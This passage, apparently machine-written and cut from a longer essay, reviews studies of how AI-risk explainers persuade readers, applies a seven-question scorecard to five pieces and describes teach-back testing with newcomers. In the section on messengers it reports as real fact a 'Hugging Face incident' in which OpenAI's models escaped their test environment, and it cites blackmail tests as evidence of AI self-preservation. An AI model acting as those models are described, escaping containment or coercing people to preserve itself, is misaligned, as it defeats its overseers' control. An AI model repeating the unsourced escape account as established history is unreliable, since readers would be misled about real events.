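| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | An article or video | None | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, follow-up | An article or video | None | 7–15% |
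| Kestin and Soares | An hour of talk and questions | None | 6% |
| Grace and Young | One argument | Text about music | 1% |

Most of the figures are near 6 or 7%. They agree partly by luck, because the questions and audiences were so different, but shifts of about this size are also normal in political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested messages and chatbot conversations about hundreds of ordinary political issues on British adults. Their figures imply that reading a 200-word message moved people by about 7 points out of 100. An explainer that shifts readers by that much is about as persuasive as an ordinary political message, and is unlikely to convert many of them.

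People who know less about AI risk seem to change their views more. At the Harvard event, those who had heard a little about it before raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Alexander's less informed readers became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for everyone, though he thought the gap could be noise. The Harvard evidence is also weak because the group whose estimates changed most had only 15 people. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge after the event, when an hour of argument may have made some people feel they had known very little.

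### Why four essays can look equally good

Alexander found no significant differences among the four AI essays. His experiment could have detected only a large difference, so style and structure may still matter.

What an experiment can detect depends on the number of readers and on how much their answers vary. The usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Suppose we want a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real difference 80% of the time. The smallest difference between two essays that it can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is:

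2.8 × √(2 ÷ readers per essay)

With 600 readers per essay, the smallest reliable difference is 0.16 standard deviations. Alexander's post doesn't give the standard deviation of the ratings. If it was 2.5 points, which is plausible for a ten-point scale, the smallest reliable difference was 0.4 points. If it was 2 or 3 points, the difference would be about 0.3 or 0.5 points.

Reading an essay raised concern by only 0.5 points. If one essay had raised it by 0.35 points and another by 0.65, almost twice as much, the experiment would still have missed the difference about 45% of the time, on the same assumption about the spread. Comparing every essay with every other takes six tests, and guarding against a false positive in any of them raises the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect to about half a point. To detect a difference of 0.2 points between two essays, Alexander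 would have needed about 2,450 readers for each.

Smaller studies have the same problem, but worse. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field gave 111 AI experts one of four readings and asked how much they agreed with nine statements before and after reading it. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, one was Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, and one was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but Field couldn't show that any reading had an effect or that the readings differed in their effects.

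Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that resist argument. That may be true, but the sample was small, with only 87 people continuing past the reading, about 22 per text. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to respond.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested four explainers on 100 Americans, who each read one and answered two questions in about three minutes. Overall, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and the results didn't differ significantly between the four texts. But the question offered three answers for "more concerned" and only one for "less concerned", which encourages readers to report more concern. There was also no control group, and 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family.

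| Study | Readers per text | Smallest reliable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | About 600 | 0.16 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 50 | 0.56 |
| Grace and Young, main poll | About 45 | 0.59 |
| Wilson | 25 | 0.79 |
| Field | About 22 | 0.84 |

The last column is in standard deviations of whatever each study measured. In studies that ask people the same question twice, that measure can be the change in each person's answer. Changes usually vary less than the answers themselves, so asking everyone the question before they read is an easy way to make a small study more sensitive. Even then, 25 readers per draft is too few to choose between two drafts.

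The same caution applies to findings about length. Cantor noted in the comments that his essay was only about a fifth as long as the others and had done almost as well. If so, a five-minute explainer is a better choice than a 25-minute one. But the Existential Risk Observatory found that longer articles raised awareness more often. It compared only a few articles, from publications as different as Vox and *The Economist*, so something other than length may explain the difference.

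### Which arguments and messengers people believe

Many writers turn first to the opinions of researchers and executives, but the evidence on how well these work is contradictory. In Grace and Young's poll, the argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates. In Wilson's study, a text about worried experts came second of four, with an average shift of 1.52 on a scale from −1 to 3. The experts in Field's study found Russell's excerpt the most convincing reading, though it didn't measurably change their views.

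This may be partly because people trust different experts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI risk. In July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped seeing the future risks as implausible scaremongering.

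This is the most encouraging result for writers who prefer describing an event to quoting a chief executive, but the evidence is quite weak. Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers, and it changed several other things between the two rounds. For example, it added an admission to the August script that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people stupider with the claim that it is dehumanising. A proper test would show each version to a random half of the same audience.

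The outlet may matter as well as the expert. In the Observatory's follow-up, items from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time* raised concern by 1.3 to 1.5 points, while two from Fox News raised it by 0.7 and 0.9. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four outlets, compared with about 58% for Fox. But people may have responded to the content rather than the outlet. The Fox video reported on the White House's response to concerns about AI, while in the CNN item, Russell explained why AI experiments should pause.

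Grace and Young found that the most effective arguments were about people and institutions losing control: AI letting some people impose a terrible future, AI spreading deadly tools, and events moving too fast to control. Arguments about AI systems with harmful goals of their own came next. Wilson's most effective text was a story about gradually losing control of AI, which scored 1.88, while a text on why an AI might take its goals literally and seek power scored 1.24. Both results suggest that newcomers may find the standard argument about an AI's goals the hardest to accept, but each text had too few readers to confirm this. The results still give writers another reason to mention misuse alongside that argument.

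Campaigners have also asked whether to talk about extinction at all. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages, four at a time from a set of 18, and had them pick the most and least compelling from each group. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose between messages, which shows how the messages rank but not whether each one works, since one will come last even if all of them do. Their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public therefore goes further than their test supports. They also used only three messages per theme, and a single odd one about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Someone raising money or collecting signatures might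 still reasonably lead with jobs, but a writer explaining existential risk can't switch to a more popular subject. The trials with control groups suggest that people who read about existential risk become somewhat more concerned.

Human-like descriptions of AI may matter less than critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles about language models and recommendation systems so that only half of the readers saw such descriptions. One version said that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The difference had little or no effect on readers' views about AI, including how much harm it does to society and whether testing can make it safe.

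That is mildly reassuring for anyone who writes that an AI "wants" something, but not conclusive, because the edited articles were neutral introductions to the technology. They made no argument that depended on the human-like words, while the case for worrying about an AI takeover can depend on them.

Another 97 people in the experiment read three articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control, the belief most relevant to the usual argument, was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everybody, so some of the fall in confidence could come from the questions. The finding about society is firmer because that question stayed the same.

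### What happened when people saw counterarguments

Grace and Young first polled 40 people, giving them a list of counterarguments with each argument. To their surprise, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose slightly overall.

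If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. So something probably pushed them downwards, and the counterarguments are the most obvious explanation. This would match the older research on two-sided messages, since the lists raised objections without answering them. But Grace and Young compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not, and they describe the whole exercise as small and scrappy.

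The lower estimates may not have been a bad result for an overview, though a campaigner might take them as a reason to leave objections out. Before reading anything, people across the polls gave an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, both well above the figures AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some people may have started with a high number because they had never thought about the question, then lowered it when they saw reasons on both sides. An explainer that had this effect would have counted as a failure in the Observatory's study, which treated every rise as a success and every fall as a failure.

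The form of the question also changed the answers. People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because two of the buttons were for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which made small numbers seem reasonable. Estimates given with sliders changed more in both directions, and Grace and Young suspect this was because people couldn't find their earlier answer again. A comparison of two explainers therefore needs the same question and answer format for both.

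### From a survey to ordinary life

All of these studies asked people to read or watch something, and many paid them for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. The researchers gave people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, and their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

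The two groups differed in more than setting, because one chatbot argued openly and the other had to avoid suspicion. Still, the survey guaranteed that people would spend several minutes on the subject, while visitors to a news site can leave after the headline. A trial in which 70% of readers finish the essay can't show how an explainer will do with those visitors.

Campaigners usually want action as well as concern, and concern is a poor guide to action. In the experiments behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was relatively effective at changing opinions but had no such advantage in getting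 signatures. A campaigner who wants people to write to politicians should therefore count the letters, because a pitch that raises concern by a point may produce no more of them than one that raises it by half a point.

### Understanding is a separate result

Readers can become more worried without following an argument, or reject one they fully understand. Their ratings of how compelling a text is can also mislead. Grace and Young's poll included a control text that was introduced, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 texts. It was also the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk, so they evidently noticed some problem with it. Anyone who had asked only how compelling the texts were would have counted a text with no argument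 as a success.

Some of these researchers asked people about their knowledge, but the answers don't show what a text taught participants. Grace and Young asked participants whether they understood the argument, which measures only their own impression of their understanding. Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms, and those who knew the AI safety terms tended to be more worried. He thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could equally be that worried people read more about the subject, which is how Alexander explained the same pattern among his own readers.

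Unlike the other researchers, Hou and colleagues gave everyone a reading test of nine questions. To remove careless readers, they dropped the 85 people out of 900 who got fewer than seven right. Only 3 of the 100 people who read about catastrophe failed, compared with 63 of the 400 who read about how language models work. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that the second subject is harder. Because of these exclusions, the published results describe people who had understood the text, but an explainer on a public website will also have readers who haven't.

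People who read a simple account of some science become more confident in their own judgement of it, which psychologists call the *easiness effect*. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople either popular science articles or articles written for experts. Those who read the popular articles agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgement of them. The two kinds of article differed in more than difficulty, so difficulty may not explain the whole result, and agreeing more is not a mistake when the claims are true. Still, an easy text may leave out complications, so that readers feel able to judge a question without the expert help they still need.

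Something like this may have happened at Harvard. Confidence rose along with the estimates, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 0.80. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But confidence would also rise if an hour with a fluent speaker had made a disputed forecast feel simpler than it is. Their survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no questions with right answers.

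Writers should still use everyday words, which helped Kerwer and colleagues' readers learn more. But they should be equally plain about what nobody knows. "Nobody has tested this on a superintelligence" is easy to read and shows why a confident verdict would be premature.

### Aiming for persuasion can cost accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how accurate AI models' claims are when the models are trying to persuade people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their mind about a political issue. An AI model then rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

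The most persuasive strategy was to have the model give people a lot of facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%.

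In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had a chatbot write at least 12 candidates for each turn of the conversation, and sent the one the model scored highest. With open-source chatbots, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy fell because replies were selected only for persuasiveness, even though nobody had asked for false claims.

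A campaign that tests a dozen openings and keeps the one that worries people most is doing much the same thing by hand. Human writers don't make things up as readily as chatbots do, but they can add a doubtful statistic or cut an inconvenient condition. The winning version may have won because of such a change, so it needs a fact-check after the test as well as before.

The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, false claims gave no persuasive advantage once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. A writer who replaces a doubtful fact with a sound one therefore probably loses very little persuasiveness, even in a pitch.

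## How to judge a finished explainer

Reliably comparing two drafts can take thousands of readers, which few writers have. But a teacher, an editor or an ordinary reader can find many of an explainer's faults in about an hour with a printout and a pen. The timings below are for a 1,400-word piece.

1. Read it once without stopping (6 minutes), then put it aside and write one sentence saying what it claims.
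2. Mark every term that a newcomer might not know and that the writer hasn't explained (5 minutes). Include ordinary words with a special meaning, such as "agent".
3. Write out the premises, including any that the argument needs but the writer left out (10 minutes).
4. Put a cross beside each premise that has no reason to support it (5 minutes). A comparison with chimpanzees or genies doesn't count as a reason.
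5. Check three to five factual claims (20 minutes).
6. Write down the strongest objection to the argument, then look for it in the text (10 minutes).
7. Write down what the writer wants the reader to think or do (4 minutes).

Writing out the premises is the most useful step because it exposes changes between the body and the conclusion that a reader would otherwise miss. In the second step of his four-step essay, Linch Zhang argues that "many" future AI systems will seek goals in the real world, but in the conclusion he drops "many" and writes, "Those minds will be goal-seeking agents". He also admits in the body that he doesn't know when vastly superhuman AI will arrive, then concludes that companies are building minds that "will soon surpass us".

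A judge checking three factual claims does better to choose them deliberately than at random. If one claim in five is wrong, three random checks will miss every error about half the time. Good choices are the claim the argument relies on most, the most surprising one and the one most likely to be out of date. If any of them is wrong, the judge should check more.

The order matters in the sixth step because a judge who starts by looking for objections in the piece will tend to accept the ones the writer chose to answer. Someone who can't think of a strong objection to a piece that warns of the risk could borrow one from Katja Grace, or from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. For a sceptical piece, they could use the usual four-step argument.

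### Seven questions

The notes from this hour are enough for the judge to answer seven questions, each worth up to two points. The judge first has to decide who the reader is, because an essay that suits an engineer may be useless to a grandparent.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger follow it? | A newcomer gets stuck before the conclusion | A newcomer gets the main idea but has to guess at some terms | A newcomer can follow the argument without looking anything up |
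| Is the chain complete? | A needed premise is missing, or most have no reason | Every premise is there, but at least one has no reason | Every premise has a reason |
| Are the facts right and dated? | A fact the argument needs is wrong or impossible to check | The argument survives, but some facts are wrong, undated or unsourced | The sample holds up, and facts that could age have dates and sources |
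| Is the confidence matched to the evidence? | The writer presents disputed steps as settled | The writer expresses doubt, but unevenly or vaguely | Readers can tell how much doubt there is and where |
| Would opponents recognise themselves? | There are no informed opponents, or only caricatures | An opponent or objection appears without the reasons behind it | The strongest objections appear in words their supporters would accept |
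| Is the purpose open? | The writer hides or disguises it | Readers have to infer it, or learn it only at the end | The writer makes it clear near the start |
| Does the length suit the reader? | The reader would give up, or learn almost nothing | The piece needs a noticeable cut or addition | The reader would finish it and get what they need |

None of the seven questions tests whether an explainer is persuasive, and campaigners have a reasonable case for adding one that does. A pitch could be clear, accurate and fair without moving anyone. An overview may also be flawed if it describes a serious danger and leaves every reader indifferent.

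A judge can't measure how persuasive an explainer is just by reading it. People who already accept a conclusion may find a weak argument for it convincing, and those who reject it may underrate a good one. Scoring persuasiveness would also reward writers for cutting objections they couldn't answer. And the scorecard has to work for both alarmed and sceptical writers, who want to move readers in opposite directions.

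A persuasive piece can also get most of its facts right and still be a poor introduction. A LessWrong commenter who read the transcript of *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all* was surprised that so few of its claims were plainly wrong, but found several misleading. The commenter thought the video was "clearly constructed to convince" and wouldn't recommend it to someone who wanted to understand AI risk. A campaigner can measure persuasion separately, once the text does well on the other questions.

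### Scoring five pieces

The scores below are for an adult who has read nothing about AI safety. This puts the one sceptical piece, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, at a disadvantage because it was written for LessWrong. The AISafety.info column covers only the opening page of its long introduction, a four-point summary of about 150 words, not the articles that page links to.

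| Question | Zhang | AISafety.info | Scribner | Reunion talk | *Ten counter-arguments* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger can follow | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain complete | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts right and dated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence matched | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Opponents recognisable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Purpose open | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Length suits reader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
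| Total out of 14 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Zhang gets full marks for the chain because he gives reasons for all four steps. Another judge could fairly give him 1, because he supports the weakest step, that AI systems "will likely develop stronger self-preservation and goal-preservation instincts", only with the blackmail tests. He loses a point for facts because several needed correcting. He also grants that companies' training methods probably work "up to a point", but then calls them a "bandaid" without giving the reasons an optimistic researcher would give. His title begins with "The case for", which makes his purpose clear. The essay is roughly 2,600 words, or 11 minutes, which is a little long for what he calls the simplest argument he knows.

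AISafety.info's summary is easy to read, but it consists almost entirely of claims without reasons, such as "AI systems may pursue their own goals, those goals may not match ours". The linked articles give reasons, but they don't help someone who reads only this page. "Experts are worried" gets 0 for facts because a reader can't tell which experts, how many or when. The page openly states its purpose at the start, which is to "explain and build a case". But on another page, AISafety.info says that when researchers disagree substantially, "we attempt to mention all major positions". By that standard, the summary should include at least a sentence on dissenting views.

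AISafety.info's 3,000-word essay *A case for AI safety* supplies the missing reasons, so its chain would score 2, but its confidence score would drop to 0. The cautious "may" in the summary becomes the section heading "AI Takeover Leads to Human Extinction". That section ends by comparing humanity to a chess novice facing a grandmaster, where "the exact path to defeat matters less than its inevitability".

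Scribner does best on confidence. His article for Axios has a "Reality check" on the odds, and he marks the takeover scenarios as things AI could do "in theory". But he gets 0 for the chain because his account of the danger begins "If this theoretical AI was misaligned from human goals" and gives no reason why it might be. An editor could fix this with one sentence: "Developers can't yet reliably set or check an AI's goals." Scribner also describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the "forerunner to superintelligence", which doesn't help a reader who knows neither term. He reports that Yann LeCun disagrees but doesn't explain why.

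The reunion speaker is the most candid about doubt, and answered the question of whether we are doomed with "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe." The talk loses a point on the chain because it asserts without argument that a superintelligence has goals. It loses another on opponents because the speaker jokes that a sceptical PhD adviser was "obviously wrong", though the speaker also mentions that good design, or a balance among many AI systems, might prevent a takeover. The speaker appeals for donations only at the end, and says that they don't benefit from the money.

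*Ten counter-arguments* has the best treatment of opponents. The author copies out each of AI Impacts' ten arguments, premise by premise, before replying, and accepts some of them completely. The first sentence calls the post "a polemic", so its purpose is just as clear. But a newcomer would get stuck on sentences like "A chatbot that doesn't understand actions or function calling won't be an x-risk". The main conclusion depends on the claim that dangerous AI is unlikely "in the foreseeable future, with the current paradigms", which the author doesn't support. The author also says that "pretty much all of technological progress is exponential", which is easy to check and wrong, since airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

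### Weighting the scores

An overview and a pitch need different strengths, so it makes sense to double different scores for each. For an overview, these are the scores for facts, confidence and opponents. For a pitch, they are the scores for whether a stranger can follow it, whether the chain is complete and whether the purpose is open. The maximum is 20 either way.

| Piece | As an overview | As a pitch |
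|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 13 | 16 |
| Reunion talk | 14 | 14 |
| Scribner | 13 | 12 |
| *Ten counter-arguments* | 12 | 11 |
| AISafety.info | 7 | 10 |

Zhang's essay scores highest as a pitch, but as an overview it scores below the reunion talk and the same as Scribner's article. The top four overviews are too close to rank, and Zhang's lead as a pitch depends on a debatable score. If another judge gave his chain a 1 instead of a 2, his pitch total would fall to 14, the same as the talk's.

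So the individual scores are more useful than the totals. A total can also hide a serious fault. Scribner's 9 out of 14, for example, hides a missing premise. An editor should fix any 0 before publication, and a 0 for facts should stop publication whatever the total.

Ideally, one person who is worried about AI and one who isn't should score a piece separately and then compare notes. Someone working alone can imagine each passage in a piece that argues for the opposite conclusion. For example, a judge who forgives the reunion speaker's joke about the adviser should also forgive a sceptic who calls a worried colleague obviously wrong.

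### Asking newcomers to retell the argument

A judge who knows the subject can only guess what a newcomer will understand. Asking five to eight newcomers to read the piece and explain it in their own words tests this directly. Nurses and doctors use a similar method called *teach-back*, in which the patient restates the instructions and the nurse explains again if something is missing or wrong. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) point out in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* that teach-back is meant to test how clearly the professional explained, not the listener's knowledge or memory.

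European guidance on medicine leaflets, in the version published by the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025), describes how to run such a test. It excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists from taking part, and a test of an AI explainer should likewise exclude people who follow the AI debate. The guidance recommends including people who don't use written documents at work and people who find written information difficult, because a text they can use will suit everyone else. The interviewer should tell participants that the test is of the document, not of them.

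Before the first interview, the writer should list the premises that a good retelling would contain. Otherwise it is tempting to accept any answer that sounds intelligent. Readers can keep the text in front of them, since this isn't a memory test, but shouldn't read their answers from it. There are three main questions:

- How would you explain this argument to a friend?
- Which step seems weakest?
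- What would change your mind?

The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* suggests some good questions to add. Asking what the writer was trying to do tests whether the purpose is as apparent as the writer thinks. Asking what might cause problems for other people helps because readers are sometimes more comfortable describing someone else's confusion than admitting to their own. The guide also tells interviewers not to correct participants, however wrong they are, and to write down the words they use.

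These invented answers show how a retelling can point to a particular fault:

| What a reader says | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The robots start to hate us." | The writer never explained what it means for an AI to "want" something | Define the word by behaviour |
| "People need to give it clearer instructions." | The reader remembers the genie and not the argument | Add that an AI may learn goals nobody gave it |
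| "Scientists say there's a 10% chance we all die within ten years." | One person's estimate looks like a consensus | Name the person and add a different estimate |
| "I can't see a weak step. It all made sense." | Every step sounds equally certain | Say which step has the least evidence |

Asking readers what would change their mind tests their understanding whether they accept or reject the conclusion. Someone who answers "if they found a way to check what an AI is really after" has understood the premise about goals. Someone who answers "if the experts stopped worrying" may have taken in only the list of famous names. A pitch could persuade both readers, but only the first can judge the next piece of news for themselves.

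### What the research on these tests supports

Research on teach-back gives only indirect support for this use. *Teach-back*, an earlier systematic review, found that 95% of studies reported the method was effective, though most measured learning immediately afterwards. In a stricter review of nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, mostly parents, Şenol and colleagues found moderately certain evidence that programmes including teach-back helped participants give children the right dose of medicine. The evidence that these programmes improved participants' knowledge was weaker.

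Most of those programmes also included other help, such as pictures or demonstrations, so teach-back may not account for all of the benefit. One trial isolated its effect by using pictures to teach parents how much toothpaste to use, either with or without teach-back. It found no significant difference in how far parents strayed from the recommended amount. A review of trials with adult patients also found no consistent effect of teach-back on knowledge.

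All of this research is about whether teach-back helps the listener learn. Experiments with documents are better evidence of whether it finds faults in a text, which is what a writer wants to know. Raynor and Bryant (2013), in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, tested a two-page summary about a cancer medicine on groups of ten people in northern England. For each of 19 important points, they wanted at least 90% of readers to find it and 90% of those who found it to explain it correctly.

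The printed original met this target on 6 of the 19 points, even though most participants said they had no problem with the language. After Raynor and Bryant rewrote the summary, a new group met the target on 14. The original did worst at explaining the document's purpose. Seven of its ten readers found the relevant passage, but none could explain it. The passage was in italics inside a box at the top, and one participant said people skip text like that because it's "the boring bit". Raynor and Bryant moved it into the main text under its own heading, and nine of the next ten people understood it. Anyone who labels an explainer as a pitch should therefore put the label in an ordinary sentence instead of a box.

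The rewrite didn't improve everything. Nine of the ten people who read the original could explain how the medicine prevents broken bones, but only seven of the ten who read the rewrite could. This difference could easily be chance, but it is a good reason to test a text again after editing it.

### How much five to eight readers can show

The idea that a handful of people is enough comes from research on websites and software. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, used a simple formula. If each problem affects a share *L* of users, the share of problems that *n* users will reveal is:

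1 − (1 − *L*)ⁿ

Nielsen put the typical value of *L* at 31%. Five users would then reveal about 84% of the problems. But this depends heavily on *L*:

| Share of readers a problem affects | Chance that 5 readers reveal it | 8 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 64% |

MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* concludes that five users will reveal most of the obvious problems but only a few of the less obvious ones. The result also depends on which five people take part. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), researchers tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. Every group of ten found at least 80%, and every group of 20 at least 95%.

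Misunderstandings of a text may be harder to find than faults in a website, because a reader can misunderstand without noticing. The closest research is on cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understand draft survey questions. *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006) used 90 interviews to compare what samples of different sizes would have revealed. Small samples missed many problems, including some serious ones, and even samples of 50 missed a few.

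A test with eight readers can therefore reveal a fault in a text, but it can't show that the text is clear. Even if 31% of all readers would misunderstand a premise, there is a one-in-twenty chance that all eight would understand it. The European guidance sets a higher standard for medicine leaflets, requiring at least 16 of 20 people to find, understand and know how to act on each point, so good results on one point can't make up for bad results on another. Small tests should also treat each point separately. If two of eight readers miss the same premise, the writer should rewrite it, however well the readers did on the rest.

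Nielsen recommended running as many small tests as one can afford. A writer who can find ten newcomers will probably learn more by interviewing five, editing the text and interviewing the other five than by interviewing all ten about the same draft. Nobody should take part twice, because people who have already discussed the argument are no longer newcomers.

### Showing the objections to a critic

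Newcomers can't tell whether a writer has treated the other side fairly, so somebody from the other side has to check. If the writer is alarmed, this could be a researcher who thinks AI will develop like an ordinary technology, and if the writer is sceptical, it should be somebody seriously worried about losing control of AI.

The best question for the critic is "Would you be willing to put your name to this paragraph as a statement of your view?" If the answer is no, the writer can ask for the smallest change that would make it yes. It also helps to ask which objection is strongest and whether the piece includes it. The writer doesn't have to let the critic rewrite the replies, or accept every suggestion, since critics have pet objections.

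Publishing first and waiting for comments is a slower way to get the same help. A commenter on *Ten counter-arguments* pointed out that "foreseeable future" was undefined, which the author could have fixed in a sentence before publication. The reunion speaker also heard afterwards from a critic, who was more worried than the speaker and shocked by the speaker's optimism about alignment. A moderately worried writer may need one critic who is more worried and one who is less.

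### Praise, shares and grade scores

People who already care about AI risk are the easiest test readers to find, but they are the wrong ones for testing clarity. A writer called Mike aimed an introduction at "smart, skeptical people who haven't thought seriously about AI safety", then asked the EA Forum, where many readers have thought about it a great deal, what he had got right or missed. Those readers could check his facts, but they were much less likely to notice an unexplained term or a missing premise, because they could fill it in from memory.

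Michael Tontchev made a similar mistake in *Outreach success* when he cited "a positive reception and a lot of agreement" from colleagues as a sign that his introduction worked. Some of them may have agreed with its claims before they read it.

Newcomers can sincerely call an explainer clear and still misunderstand it. The *Plain Language Guide Series* describes a letter to American veterans that used the term "service-connected disability". Everyone who read it said it was clear, but one veteran thought the term meant a disability from an accident at work, and another thought it covered only injuries in combat. Several would have done something other than what the agency wanted. "Loss of control" could easily cause the same trouble in an explainer about AI. One reader might imagine a robot uprising and another a computer crash, and asking them whether the explainer was clear would not reveal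 the difference.

Share counts are worse evidence, because people can share a piece without reading it. A large count may reflect the headline, the author's fame or the week's news. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts were hugely popular but barely explained the danger. A campaigner who wants attention has good reason to count shares, but a writer can't learn from them which premise readers misunderstood.

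A readability score at least describes the text itself, but *Making leaflets clearer* calls readability formulas a rough yardstick, less rigorous than the face-to-face tests that medicine leaflets must pass in Europe. A writer with only one free afternoon should spend a few minutes on the score and the rest testing the explainer on someone who has never heard the argument.
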